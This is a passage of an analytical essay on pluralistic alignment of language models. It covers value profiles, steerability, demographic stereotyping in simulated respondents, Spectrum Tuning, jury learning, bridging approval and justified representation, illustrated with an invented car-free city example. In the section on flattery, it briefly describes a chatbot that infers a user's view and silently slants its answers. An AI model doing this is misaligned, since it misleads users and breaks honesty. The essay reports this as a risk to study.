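Most people can't describe their values as a list of numbers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that description. On the four largest datasets, these profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. The profiles also predicted ratings better than demographic details in four of the five datasets with demographic data. The exception was a survey of political opinion, where party and ideology are strong predictors.

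People can read a value profile, and the predictions follow from it in ways that make sense. When asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the model gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and gave "immoral" 94% with one that stressed the collective good. Another model matched profiles to predictions correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. A user could therefore correct a wrong profile, which matters because the profile is a guess and several sets of values could explain the same ratings. Some people will also object to a company inferring their values at all, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to let people write their own profiles.

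Developers can also build an adjustable trade-off into training. One such method, multi-objective direct preference optimization, combines two objectives according to a weight, and each weight produces a different model. To find out when this is worth doing, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often two objectives favoured different answers in the same pair. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4%, and no weight improved both. Users therefore need some control over length but not over correctness.

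On data rated by GPT-4 rather than by people, the conflict count wrongly predicted that the objectives would improve together. They never did, largely because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. Training a model for every possible weight also takes a lot of compute, so Tsoi and Dönmez tried using the nearest existing model and blending the two nearest ones. Both methods helped, but neither reliably matched a model trained at the weight the user wanted.

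Directly controlling a model's internals hasn't replaced prompting. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) describes attempts to push models towards particular ethical frameworks by altering their internal activations. No setting met the researchers' standard for usefulness, but prompting did make models favour the requested framework. Steering also gets harder as requests get more exact, according to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026). Getting a model to argue against the closure is probably easier than getting it to do so from one resident's particular mix of reasons.

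### Stereotypes

The most serious objection to steering is that a model may caricature the group it is supposed to represent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people. They measured η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% for real Americans and as high as 67% for the models, and larger models were no better.

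The models were also poor at predicting individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No model beat the table on American attitudes, and on an international survey of values the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite problem. The typical difference between groups was about a fifth as large in the models' answers as among real respondents. Even with full demographic profiles, the models missed 55% of the real differences, and about one in nine of those they did produce were in the wrong direction.

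Part of this conflict comes from the measures. If a model gives every conservative the same answer, η² goes up even when the average conservative and the average liberal are close together. The measures can't explain all of the conflict, since Chen and colleagues also found that models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. My best guess is that the rest depends on how familiar the stereotype is, but neither study tests this directly.

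 Models may exaggerate the differences that everyone has heard of, such as those between liberals and conservatives, and miss the less familiar ones.

Demographic labels in prompts seem to work worst for minorities. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared their ratings with those of people from each group. With no label in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Adding a label moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness.

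One example involves an angry, sweary comment about laws that tell women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one put it in the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When prompted to judge as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four people are far too few to show what women in general think, but the example illustrates how a label such as "woman" can make a divided group look united.

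Giving a model more information about the person helps somewhat. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), five of seven models exaggerated group differences when given a short demographic profile, but only two did when given a dialogue with the person instead. Even then, all seven pulled individuals towards their group's average. This suggests steering models by values rather than by group membership where possible. For example, "Give priority to access for people with limited mobility" is a clear instruction, whereas "Answer as a resident with limited mobility" is ambiguous because 6 of those residents support the closure and 9 oppose it.

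### Flattery and separate sources

A steerable model will tell users what they want to hear if they ask it to. Someone who requests the best case against the closure at least knows that the answer is one-sided. The problem is worse when a chatbot infers from earlier conversations that the user opposes the closure and slants its answers that way without saying so.

How far this counts against steerable pluralism depends on what the term includes. Ziems and colleagues treat personalisation as a form of it. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two because predicting what one user likes doesn't show that a model can represent anyone else. Their distinction is useful here because flattery is mainly a danger of personalisation that the user didn't ask for. A developer could reduce the danger by showing users which condition is in force and letting it affect only values. Supporters and opponents of the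 closure would then get the same trade figures from the neighbouring city, but different arguments about what to do.

Open steering could still leave people with separate sources. There is an incentive to offer it because it would be popular: each side likes the answer that argues its own case far better than the compromise R. However, as the research on neutrality showed, the direct evidence that chatbots are dividing the public is weak. Steering also lets an opponent of the closure ask for the strongest case in favour, which R would never provide. Whether steerable models divide people probably depends on how often people ask for the other side's case.

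Many users will never state a view. The developer still has to decide what those users see, so even a perfectly steerable model needs another target for its default answers.

### Who may set the condition

Sorensen and colleagues accept in their roadmap that someone has to decide which attributes a model may adopt, and that a developer may want to rule out some, such as hate speech. The person asking the question often doesn't choose the attribute the model adopts. For example, a company or public body that uses a model may want it to follow the organisation's policy.

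Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether models can weigh factors the way a chosen organisation does. They estimated how much weight the organisation gave to each factor in its past decisions, did the same for the model's decisions, and compared the two sets of weights. A score of 1 means the same pattern of weights, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern. On 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions about fair trials, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84 without guidance. Telling the models how the court weighed the factors raised the lowest score to about 0.70 and made little difference to those that were already high.

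The results were very different for historical decisions on consumer credit in Germany. The lender had given about as much weight to applicants' sex and marital status as to their housing, and nearly as much to whether they were foreign workers. Five models relied on these characteristics less than the lender did. When given a description of the lender's policy, they moved only slightly towards it, and none scored above 0.21 for fidelity. The models failed on this measure, but a faithful model would have copied the lender's discrimination, and a fidelity score doesn't measure whether a policy deserves to be followed.

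A model's resistance to steering can also vary by language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted a good deal in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4's answers shifted much more in Romanian and Chinese than in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have overestimated its resistance.

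### How training narrows the spread of answers

A model trained only to continue text has some tendency towards distributional pluralism, because it learns to produce each continuation about as often as it appears in the training data. Later training usually weakens this. In the roadmap's tests, the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between Gemma 7B's answers and those of US survey respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after alignment training. Some of the lost variety may reappear inside longer answers, as it did in the comparison by Lake and colleagues, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to match a population.

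*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in three families of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and developed a way to reverse it. The training data covers more than 90 tasks and includes survey answers, ratings and random draws from known distributions. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model starts from its pretrained state and learns to predict only the outputs. The description doesn't determine the first output, so the model predicts it best by spreading probability over all plausible outputs. With each further output, the model can adjust its predictions to the person or process that produced them.

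**Spectrum Tuning compared with other training, averaged over three model families**

| Version of the model | Divergence from the target frequencies | Distinct valid answers in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The last column comes from tasks with many correct answers, where the model saw only a description. The pretrained models mostly gave invalid answers, while the instruction-tuned ones gave valid answers but kept repeating them.

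Spectrum Tuning mainly restores the spread of answers that ordinary training loses. It matched the target frequencies better than the pretrained models did in 10 of 21 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. Its advantage is that it also keeps over 90% of the probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the pretrained models. But the tuned models had weaker general abilities than instruction-tuned ones, and often ignored requests such as "in five words". The frequency tests also used short answers with a fixed set of options. Matching the frequency of whole arguments about a city centre would be harder, because someone would first have to decide which arguments count as the same.

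The narrowing also affects steerability. Sorensen and colleagues tested how well models adapt to examples in the prompt, for instance by predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. The researchers suspect that this tuning gives models strong default answers that a few examples can't change.

Someone who only wants to estimate public opinion may not need a model whose answers vary. Chen and colleagues asked their models to state a probability for each option instead of picking one. On the US survey, this reduced the divergence from real frequencies from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. A model can therefore describe a spread of opinion fairly well without reproducing it in its own answers.

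### The right total from the wrong groups

A close match to the whole population can hide large errors about the people in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's two equal groups, 80% of one and 20% of the other favor option A. If a model swaps these figures, the total variation distance is 0.6 within each group but zero overall, because the errors cancel.

When a group is small, a large error in its predicted percentage can be offset in the total by a much smaller percentage-point error for everyone else. In the car-free example, 6 of the 15 residents with limited mobility and 54 of the other 85 support the closure. Suppose a model predicts that all 15 support it, along with 45 of the others. The total is still 60, but the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about the residents with limited mobility and by about 11 points about everyone else.

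Real models make similar errors. Chen and colleagues tested models that matched overall US opinion well, but using them to find which group held an attitude most strongly gave the wrong group about half the time. The remedy is to report the distance for each group as well as the total, but this requires enough people in each group. If the 15 residents were a random sample of people with limited mobility, the estimate that 40% support the closure would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

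### Compared with bridging approval

Steering serves a user with settled values better than bridging does. A resident who has decided to oppose the closure and has to speak at a council meeting needs Q, and R would not help. But the council can adopt only one rule about who may drive into the centre, and a steerable model can write a good speech for every side without bringing them closer to agreeing on one. Developers face the same problem when they have to choose one policy for all users, such as which requests the model should refuse.

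Distributional matching is the better target for simulating a survey. A planner who wants to know how residents would respond to a consultation needs the figures 54, 31 and 15, which an answer that both sides approve of doesn't contain. Matching those frequencies is of little use to a resident who asks for advice once, because the model's answers are balanced only across many conversations. The resident gets one randomly drawn answer, which argues against the closure 31 times in 100 and may not indicate that a neighbour would get the opposite advice.

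Matching a population also means matching its mistakes and prejudices. If 40% of residents wrongly believe that a closure ruined the shops in the neighbouring city, a faithful model will repeat the claim 40 times in 100. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable views, but its answers would then no longer match the population. Removing the error would make the simulation worse for the planner, who needs to know how many residents believe the claim, but a resident who asks what happened to the shops should get the trade figures.

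## Jury learning and the choice of who decides

A steerable model can produce arguments for every side, but a developer who needs one answer for everybody still has to decide whose judgment counts. Under jury learning, the developer sets the number of seats for each kind of person, and a model predicts how people in those seats would vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents the method for any task on which raters disagree and tests it on toxic comment detection. Developers usually train such software on raters' majority votes, so it overrides minorities even though nobody chose that.

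### How a jury reaches a verdict

The method needs a dataset that links each rating to a rater and records some facts about that rater, such as race, gender and politics. It then works in five steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in the data would judge a new item, from the item's text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past ratings.
2. The developer allots the seats, for example six to women and six to men.
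3. The program fills each seat with a random rater who fits it, and predicts that person's judgment.
4. It averages the jurors' predictions.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for 100 juries and returns the median of the averages.

For a jury of 12, the result for an item x is

verdict(x) = median over juries J of (1/12) × (sum of r̂_i(x) over the jurors i in J)

where r̂_i(x) is juror i's predicted rating. The median limits the damage from a few odd juries or badly modelled jurors, though not from errors that affect most of them. The program also reports how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently.

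The allocation of jury seats can vary by item. For a comment that contains a reclaimed slur, a moderator might give more seats to the group the slur targets. The program can also search for a "counterfactual jury", which would reverse the verdict with the fewest seats changed.

### The original results

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). On new comments, the model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from identifying the individual rater. Among the racial groups reported, the error fell most for Black raters, from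 1.12 to 0.65. For 550 juries of ten people, the model's error in predicting the jury's actual average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries of 12, and analysed 16 of these. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual. Without a comparison to a jury of typical raters, it's unclear how much of this change came from the choice of jurors, because modelling raters individually would probably have changed some verdicts by itself.

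### Seats in the car-free example

A developer could divide the 100 residents into three groups for a jury: the 15 people with limited mobility, the 54 supporters without it, and the 31 opponents without it. Suppose each juror approves or disapproves of each answer, and the answer with the most expected approvals wins.

In the first group, 44% of people approve of S, compared with 39% in the second and 93% in the third. On a jury with four seats for each group, the expected number of approvals is 4 × (0.44 + 0.39 + 0.93), or about 7 out of 12.

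**Expected approvals from a jury of 12 (invented figures)**

| Seats | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 supporters, 4 opponents, 4 with limited mobility | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 supporters, 5 opponents, 3 with limited mobility | 4.9 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

P wins when seats are proportional to population, as it does in a plain count of approvals, but S wins when the three groups have equal seats. Equal seats give residents with limited mobility a third of the jury, but S overtakes P once they have about 23% of the seats, if the other two groups keep their relative sizes. These residents make up 15% of the population.

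Equal seats would also give the jury about 5.6 supporters of the closure and 6.4 opponents, although 60% of residents support it. A developer who only wanted to protect people with limited mobility would also have turned the majority into a minority on the jury. The result is fragile, because moving one seat from people with limited mobility to the other opponents makes Q the winner.

### Juries for language models

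Gordon and colleagues' juries judged existing comments, but the same approach can choose between answers that a language model might give. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which score a model's answers by the separate judgments of a stated jury. The developer must specify the jurors and a welfare function that combines their scores. One family of functions has a single setting, α:

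w_α = ((1/n) × Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here j_i is juror i's score for the answer and n is the number of jurors. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. At α = 1 it is undefined, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) takes its place. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose two jurors score one answer 0.9 and 0.4 and another 0.6 and 0.6. The first answer wins at α = 0, the two tie at α = 1, and the second wins at any higher α.

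Bridging approval fits into this framework if each opposing group has one seat and its approval rate is its score. Setting α = 1 then ranks answers by the product of the rates, and an infinite α ranks them by the lowest rate (maximin). The roadmap cites Community Notes as an example of the approach. As with the groups in MaxMin-RLHF, different jurors' scores may not be comparable. The roadmap also warns that averaging them gives a few people with extreme scores too much influence.

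Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built a jury that selects a language model's answer. Each juror is a weighted mix of a few shared reward models, so adding a person takes only a small number of comparisons. The jurors rank several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman tested this on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using invented jurors with 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century values.

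Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four voting rules. Mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under two rules and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the other two. The test is small and Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, but it suggests that allotting seats doesn't alone settle the outcome when the jurors are very different, so the developer has to justify the voting rule too.

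Other recent "juries" include no real people. In *CyberJurors* (2026), language models play invented characters who rule on disputes between online buyers and sellers. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models simulate jurors in criminal cases and found that a juror's assigned ideology strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Since models often caricature the groups they imitate, this is weak evidence about how real jurors would differ. Researchers also use "jury" for a panel of models that grade other models' work. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), such models make correlated errors, so a large panel provides far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

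### Seats and vetoes

A jury gives each group a number of votes, so the other jurors can outvote any one group, whereas bridging gives every recognised group something close to a veto. If S were not available, the jury with equal seats would choose Q, even though only 9% of the supporters without limited mobility approve of it. Maximin across the same three groups would choose R, because its lowest approval rate in any group is 13%.

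Jury votes suit decisions that affect some people much more than others. For example, the developer can give residents with limited mobility two, four or six seats on a jury, depending on how much their stake should matter. Bridging has no simple way to give a group extra weight, because a group either counts in the score or doesn't.

The jury's value judgment is also easier to see, because anyone can read "four, four, four" and object to it. With bridging, much of the value judgment lies in how the developer draws the groups. For example, maximin picks R if the groups are the two sides of the dispute, and S if they are the three groups on this jury. When an algorithm infers the groups from past ratings, as in Community Notes, people outside the company may find it hard to tell what the choice was.

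### Who allots the seats

Seat allocations can be abused even when they are visible. Gordon and colleagues leave the allocation to whoever runs the system, and acknowledge that this person could exclude a relevant group or seat racists. They also worry that a platform could blame the jury for the platform's own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the public try out other juries. This would help, but a developer who sees the verdicts first can choose the seats that produce the verdict they want. A developer who wanted Q could move one seat, and the resulting split of four, five and three would still look reasonable. Developers should therefore set the seat allocation before they see the verdicts.

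A lottery removes some of this discretion. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 people who had compared chatbot answers, they drew a panel of 145 who roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They then trained one model on the panel's choices and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers against the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI, and the model trained on the panel's choices won 61.8% of the time.

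The researchers also trained a model on everyone's choices, weighted by each person's chance of selection. They proved that this optimises the same objective as the panel method does on average over many lotteries, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. Much of the panel's advantage may therefore have come from something other than representativeness, such as which 145 people the lottery picked. In the car-free example, a representative panel would most likely choose P, which does little to help residents with limited mobility.

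Whether those residents deserve extra seats depends on why the developer is asking people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some question, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Raters who provide evidence should know the subject, while raters with authority should be a random or representative group. Coyne recommends dividing the task and using the role that fits each part.

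In the car-free case, people with limited mobility probably know best whether the exemptions would work, so there is good reason to give them extra jury seats on that question. Their knowledge of kerbs and parking doesn't justify giving them a larger say over what a city centre is for. They might still deserve one because the policy would burden them more, but the developer would have to make that fairness argument openly.

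### Labels and missing data

Jury seats usually go to demographic groups, which can be poor stand-ins for views. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings on five tasks, including judging offensiveness and politeness. Adding age, gender, race and education barely helped for new raters. It helped for raters already in the training data, but much less than adding an identifying number for each rater. Those gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique, so the model could use it to identify them.

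Group information improved Gordon and colleagues' predictions, and *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that race and opinions about online toxicity were among the most useful predictors of a person's ratings. But the demographic details that raters give can be unreliable. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that some raters in the data used for jury learning gave conflicting details about themselves, such as two different age groups. This may explain why the numbers of male and female raters in Gordon and colleagues' test data add up to 13,062 when there were only 11,262 people.

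Developers could allot jury seats by values instead. In their work on value profiles, Sorensen and colleagues clustered raters by the descriptions that best predicted their ratings. On a toxicity dataset and a US opinion survey, two clusters kept more than half of the usable information about individual raters. Clustering worked less well on two other datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgments.

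Even with good labels, the model has to predict each juror correctly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition to predict how individual people had labelled texts. On irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Systems did much better on some other tasks, and examples of a person's past labels helped a lot. But every person in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new person's labels.

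Errors in predicting a small group's votes do the most damage when that group has extra seats. With four seats for 15 people, each resident with limited mobility sits on 27% of the juries, while each supporter from the largest group sits on 7%. If the model has learned nothing about the 15 and predicts that they will vote like everyone else, R wins the jury with equal seats, with 7.6 expected approvals, and S comes last with 5.0. The published seating plan would still show four seats for people with limited mobility, but the votes in those seats would be based on other residents' opinions. Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting the error for each group, and they block seats for groups with too few raters. For a group of 15, asking the residents directly would be safer than predicting their votes.

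## How cross-group approval can leave out a minority

Asking a small group directly is safer than predicting its votes, but it only helps if the scoring rule uses the answers. Bridging approval gives a low score to an answer that one group hates, but it can still leave out a legitimate minority view, meaning one that a small group holds and that is neither a plain factual error nor a call to harm others. People dispute which views qualify, but the wish for exemptions among the 15 residents with limited mobility clearly does. Their view can drop out because the score doesn't count them as a group, a vaguer answer wins, larger groups agree against them, or they reject every answer on offer.

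### Groups that the score does not count

Maximin picks R when the groups are the two sides of the car-free dispute. It picks S when residents with limited mobility count as a third group, because R's approval rate among those residents is lower than S's rate in any of the three groups.

**Approval with three groups instead of two (invented figures)**

| Answer | For, other residents (54) | Against, other residents (31) | Limited mobility (15) | Lowest of these three | Lowest with two groups |
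|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: argues for the closure | 96% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Q: argues against it | 9% | 90% | 60% | 9% | 10% |
| R: vague compromise | 59% | 68% | 13% | 13% | 55% |
| S: sets out all three positions | 44% | 39% | 93% | 39% | 50% |

Each resident's opinion is the same in the last two columns. R does well with both sides even though 13 of the 15 residents with limited mobility disapprove of it, because they make up only a tenth of the supporters and under a quarter of the opponents.

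Counting more groups could include the minority, but someone has to think of those groups first. It also makes it harder to satisfy every group. In this example, the best lowest score falls from 55% to 39%, and it would fall again if the developer added another group that disliked S. Inferring the groups from past ratings, as Community Notes does, removes the need to think of them in advance, provided that the model can represent the relevant split.

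The Community Notes model places every rater on a single line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one line is enough. They fitted the model to X's public ratings with one, two and three lines, and measured how well each version predicted ratings left out of the fitting. A second line cut the typical error by 6%, about a quarter of the improvement from the first, and a third line added almost nothing. The extra lines gave no improvement when they shuffled the ratings at random. Raters' positions estimated without any notes on COVID or Ukraine still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both topics.

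The main axis seems to separate left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID vaccines and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests mostly on where topics fall along the axis, and the test with the two missing topics doesn't confirm it.

Notes that divide raters along the second line are much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also divided raters least along the second line, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Raters at one end of the second line found the unpublished notes in this last group helpful, but in a model with only one line, the same notes look mildly unpopular.

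This doesn't show that a second line would get the notes published. Publication depends on a note's intercept, and these notes had low intercepts in the two-line version too. Some of them may be less helpful. Raters also spread gradually along the second line, so there is no clear minority at one end. Andreou and Sirivianos don't choose between requiring agreement on both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it on either, which would be more permissive. Their study is good evidence that X's model misses a real division among raters, but much weaker evidence about who is disadvantaged as a result.

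A group can also be too small to supply enough ratings. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek figure was 11.7%, so the lower publication rate seems to come from a shortage of raters rather than from the scoring rule treating these notes worse.

### Vague and moderate winners

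R's success with two groups illustrates a wider problem. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that both sets of fans like are about Kadeem Allen, who has played for both teams. A bridging rule would therefore fill the page with posts about Allen and push down most of what the fans came to discuss. Revel, Milli and colleagues worry that bridging between left and right could favour moderate comments in the same way, at the expense of people with more ideological views.

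Community Notes shows a similar pattern across topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, but 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Hardly anyone defends scams, so raters have little disagreement to bridge. This skew may be acceptable for a fact-checking service, but a model trained on the same scores would get most of its rewards on questions where bridging matters least.

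Principles can be vague too. The public constitution in "Collective Constitutional AI" includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and, elsewhere, the one that is "most acceptable". Every group can agree to this wording because it commits nobody to anything. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal essay that compares training a model with guiding a judge, discusses how a model given a general principle fills in the meaning from its training data, which may favour the perspectives most common there. A minority could therefore agree to a principle and then find that the model applies it as the majority would.

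One reply is that vague answers win mainly when no better answer is available. The balanced answers in PARETO gave each side's actual arguments and still came closest to equal approval on most issues. Stray and colleagues sorted comments from people who strongly disliked an answer and found complaints about generic or boilerplate talking points. Readers seem to rate some kinds of vague answers lower, so developers should include specific answers among the candidates.

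This reply works less well for principles, because people vote on them without seeing the answers those principles lead to. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of the model's behaviour.

### Large groups that agree against a small one

Ovadya and Thorburn raise a more worrying case, in which the left and right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Suppose 100 people are split equally between left and right, with five members of the minority on each side. On each side, 36 of the other 45 people agree with a statement hostile to the minority, and no member of the minority does. The statement's approval is 72% on both sides, well above what R or S received from supporters and opponents of the closure.

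Here the rule selects something that harms the minority, which is different from overlooking the need for exemptions. Ovadya and Thorburn say that bridging may be too neutral a goal in such cases, and suggest extra limits on the kinds of bridging a system encourages. They also warn that bridging one divide can make another worse.

They present this case as a possibility and don't measure how often it occurs. The public constitution is mildly reassuring, since it includes principles against bigotry and for making the model accessible to people with disabilities. However, Huang and colleagues removed hateful and offensive statements before the vote, so their results don't show how such statements would have scored.

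Counting the minority as a group would reduce the hostile statement's lowest score to zero. But the developer would need to know who belongs to the minority, which can be sensitive information, and would need enough of its members in the sample. A fixed rule against demeaning people is probably more dependable for very small groups, but someone has to write the rule, and it has to override approval when the two conflict.

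### A veto without a voice

Recognizing a minority as a separate group doesn't help much if its members reject every answer. Suppose all 15 residents with limited mobility reject all four answers. They reject even S, because its exemptions cover people who drive but not people who rely on lifts from relatives. The lowest group score and the product of the group scores are then zero for every answer, so neither formula can rank them. If the developer breaks the tie by looking only at the other two groups, R wins with a lowest score of 59%. R is also the answer that won when the residents weren't recognized as a group.

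A vote against an answer doesn't show what would be better, so a group needs some way to add or change the options. Polis lets participants submit their own statements. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models that Google DeepMind researchers built to find common ground, also lets participants criticise a draft. Members of a small group first write down their opinions. The system then generates many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects a winner by a voting rule. The members write critiques, and the system produces revised statements for another vote.

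*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to each side's size. After the critiques, the statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, so the chance to object seems to have increased minorities' influence.

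That result depends on a fairly indirect measurement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers converted each opinion and each winning statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then estimated which weighted mixture of the opinions best reproduced the winner. A large weight on minority opinions means that the winning statement resembles what the minority wrote, not that the minority approved of it. "Minority" meant the smaller side on an initial agree-or-disagree question. In the car-free case, that would be the opponents of the closure, and residents with limited mobility would be spread across both sides.

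Chooi and colleagues also object that the finding is only an average. The system uses the Schulze method, a majoritarian voting rule that can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues note that a developer could replace it with a rule that gives minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system was tested with several rules, including one based only on the most dissatisfied participant.

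### Guaranteeing a place on the list

Justified representation replaces this kind of average with a guarantee, but it applies only when choosing several items. Suppose n people approve or disapprove of various items, and someone has to choose k of the items. A group is cohesive if all its members approve of at least one item in common. Justified representation requires every cohesive group of at least n/k people to have at least one member who approves of a chosen item.

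Revel and colleagues illustrate this with six users and three places for comments, where any two users who like the same comment are a large enough group. The three comments with the highest cross-group approval appeal to the same two users, one from each political side. The other four users get no comment they like, although they form two pairs that each agree on a comment. The rule finds such groups from the approvals alone, so it needs no demographic labels and adapts to each question.

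They tested the requirement on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, collected in two sessions of about 300 participants each on Remesh, a consultation tool similar to Polis. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments using one of three scores: the total number of approvals, the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, or a classifier's rating of qualities such as compassion and reasoning. They then repeated the selection with justified representation as a constraint. Their algorithm first adds comments until every sufficiently large, cohesive group is represented, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

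**Choosing eight comments with and without justified representation**

| Score | Users who approve of none of the eight | The same, with the constraint | Questions that met the requirement without it | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 50% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% | 100% | 1.18 |

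The loss in cross-group approval is measured by the ratio of the total score of the eight comments chosen without the constraint to the total score of those chosen with it. At a ratio of 1.06, the constrained list keeps about 94% of the unconstrained list's score. The loss was small partly because the algorithm never needed more than two of the eight places to represent every large enough group.

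Bridging by itself left out 15% of users, only slightly fewer than the 18% left out by a plain count of approvals. The classifier did far better, although it has no information about who approves of what. Revel and colleagues suggest that a compassionate or well-reasoned comment may appeal to many kinds of people, whereas the bridging score covered only three political groups. They also suggest that the classifier's advantage could come from how votes were estimated. Each participant voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's software predicted the rest. It may have predicted more approval for longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher. All the percentages in the table depend on those predictions, and nobody has tested the new lists on live users.

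In theory, requiring representation can lower the score much more. For any score that gives zero to an item nobody approves of, the requirement can reduce the best possible score by at most a factor of k. A list that meets the requirement can start with the highest-scoring item, then add any item approved by at least n/k of the people who still have nothing they approve of on the list. At least one person approved of the first item, so fewer than n people remain, and this takes at most k − 1 further items. The finished list includes the top item, and no list of k items can score more than k times as much as that item. With maximin as the score, the reduction can reach a factor of k, so a list of eight could lose seven eighths of its cross-group approval.

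The bound is much lower when opinion falls into a few clusters. If there are γ clusters, fewer than k, and the members of each all approve of some common item, γ items are enough to represent everyone. The other k − γ places can go to the highest-scoring items, which gives

price ≤ k / (k − γ)

With eight places and three clusters, the price is at most 1.6. Revel and colleagues proved a similar bound for clusters whose members only roughly agree. That bound rises as opinions within the clusters become more varied.

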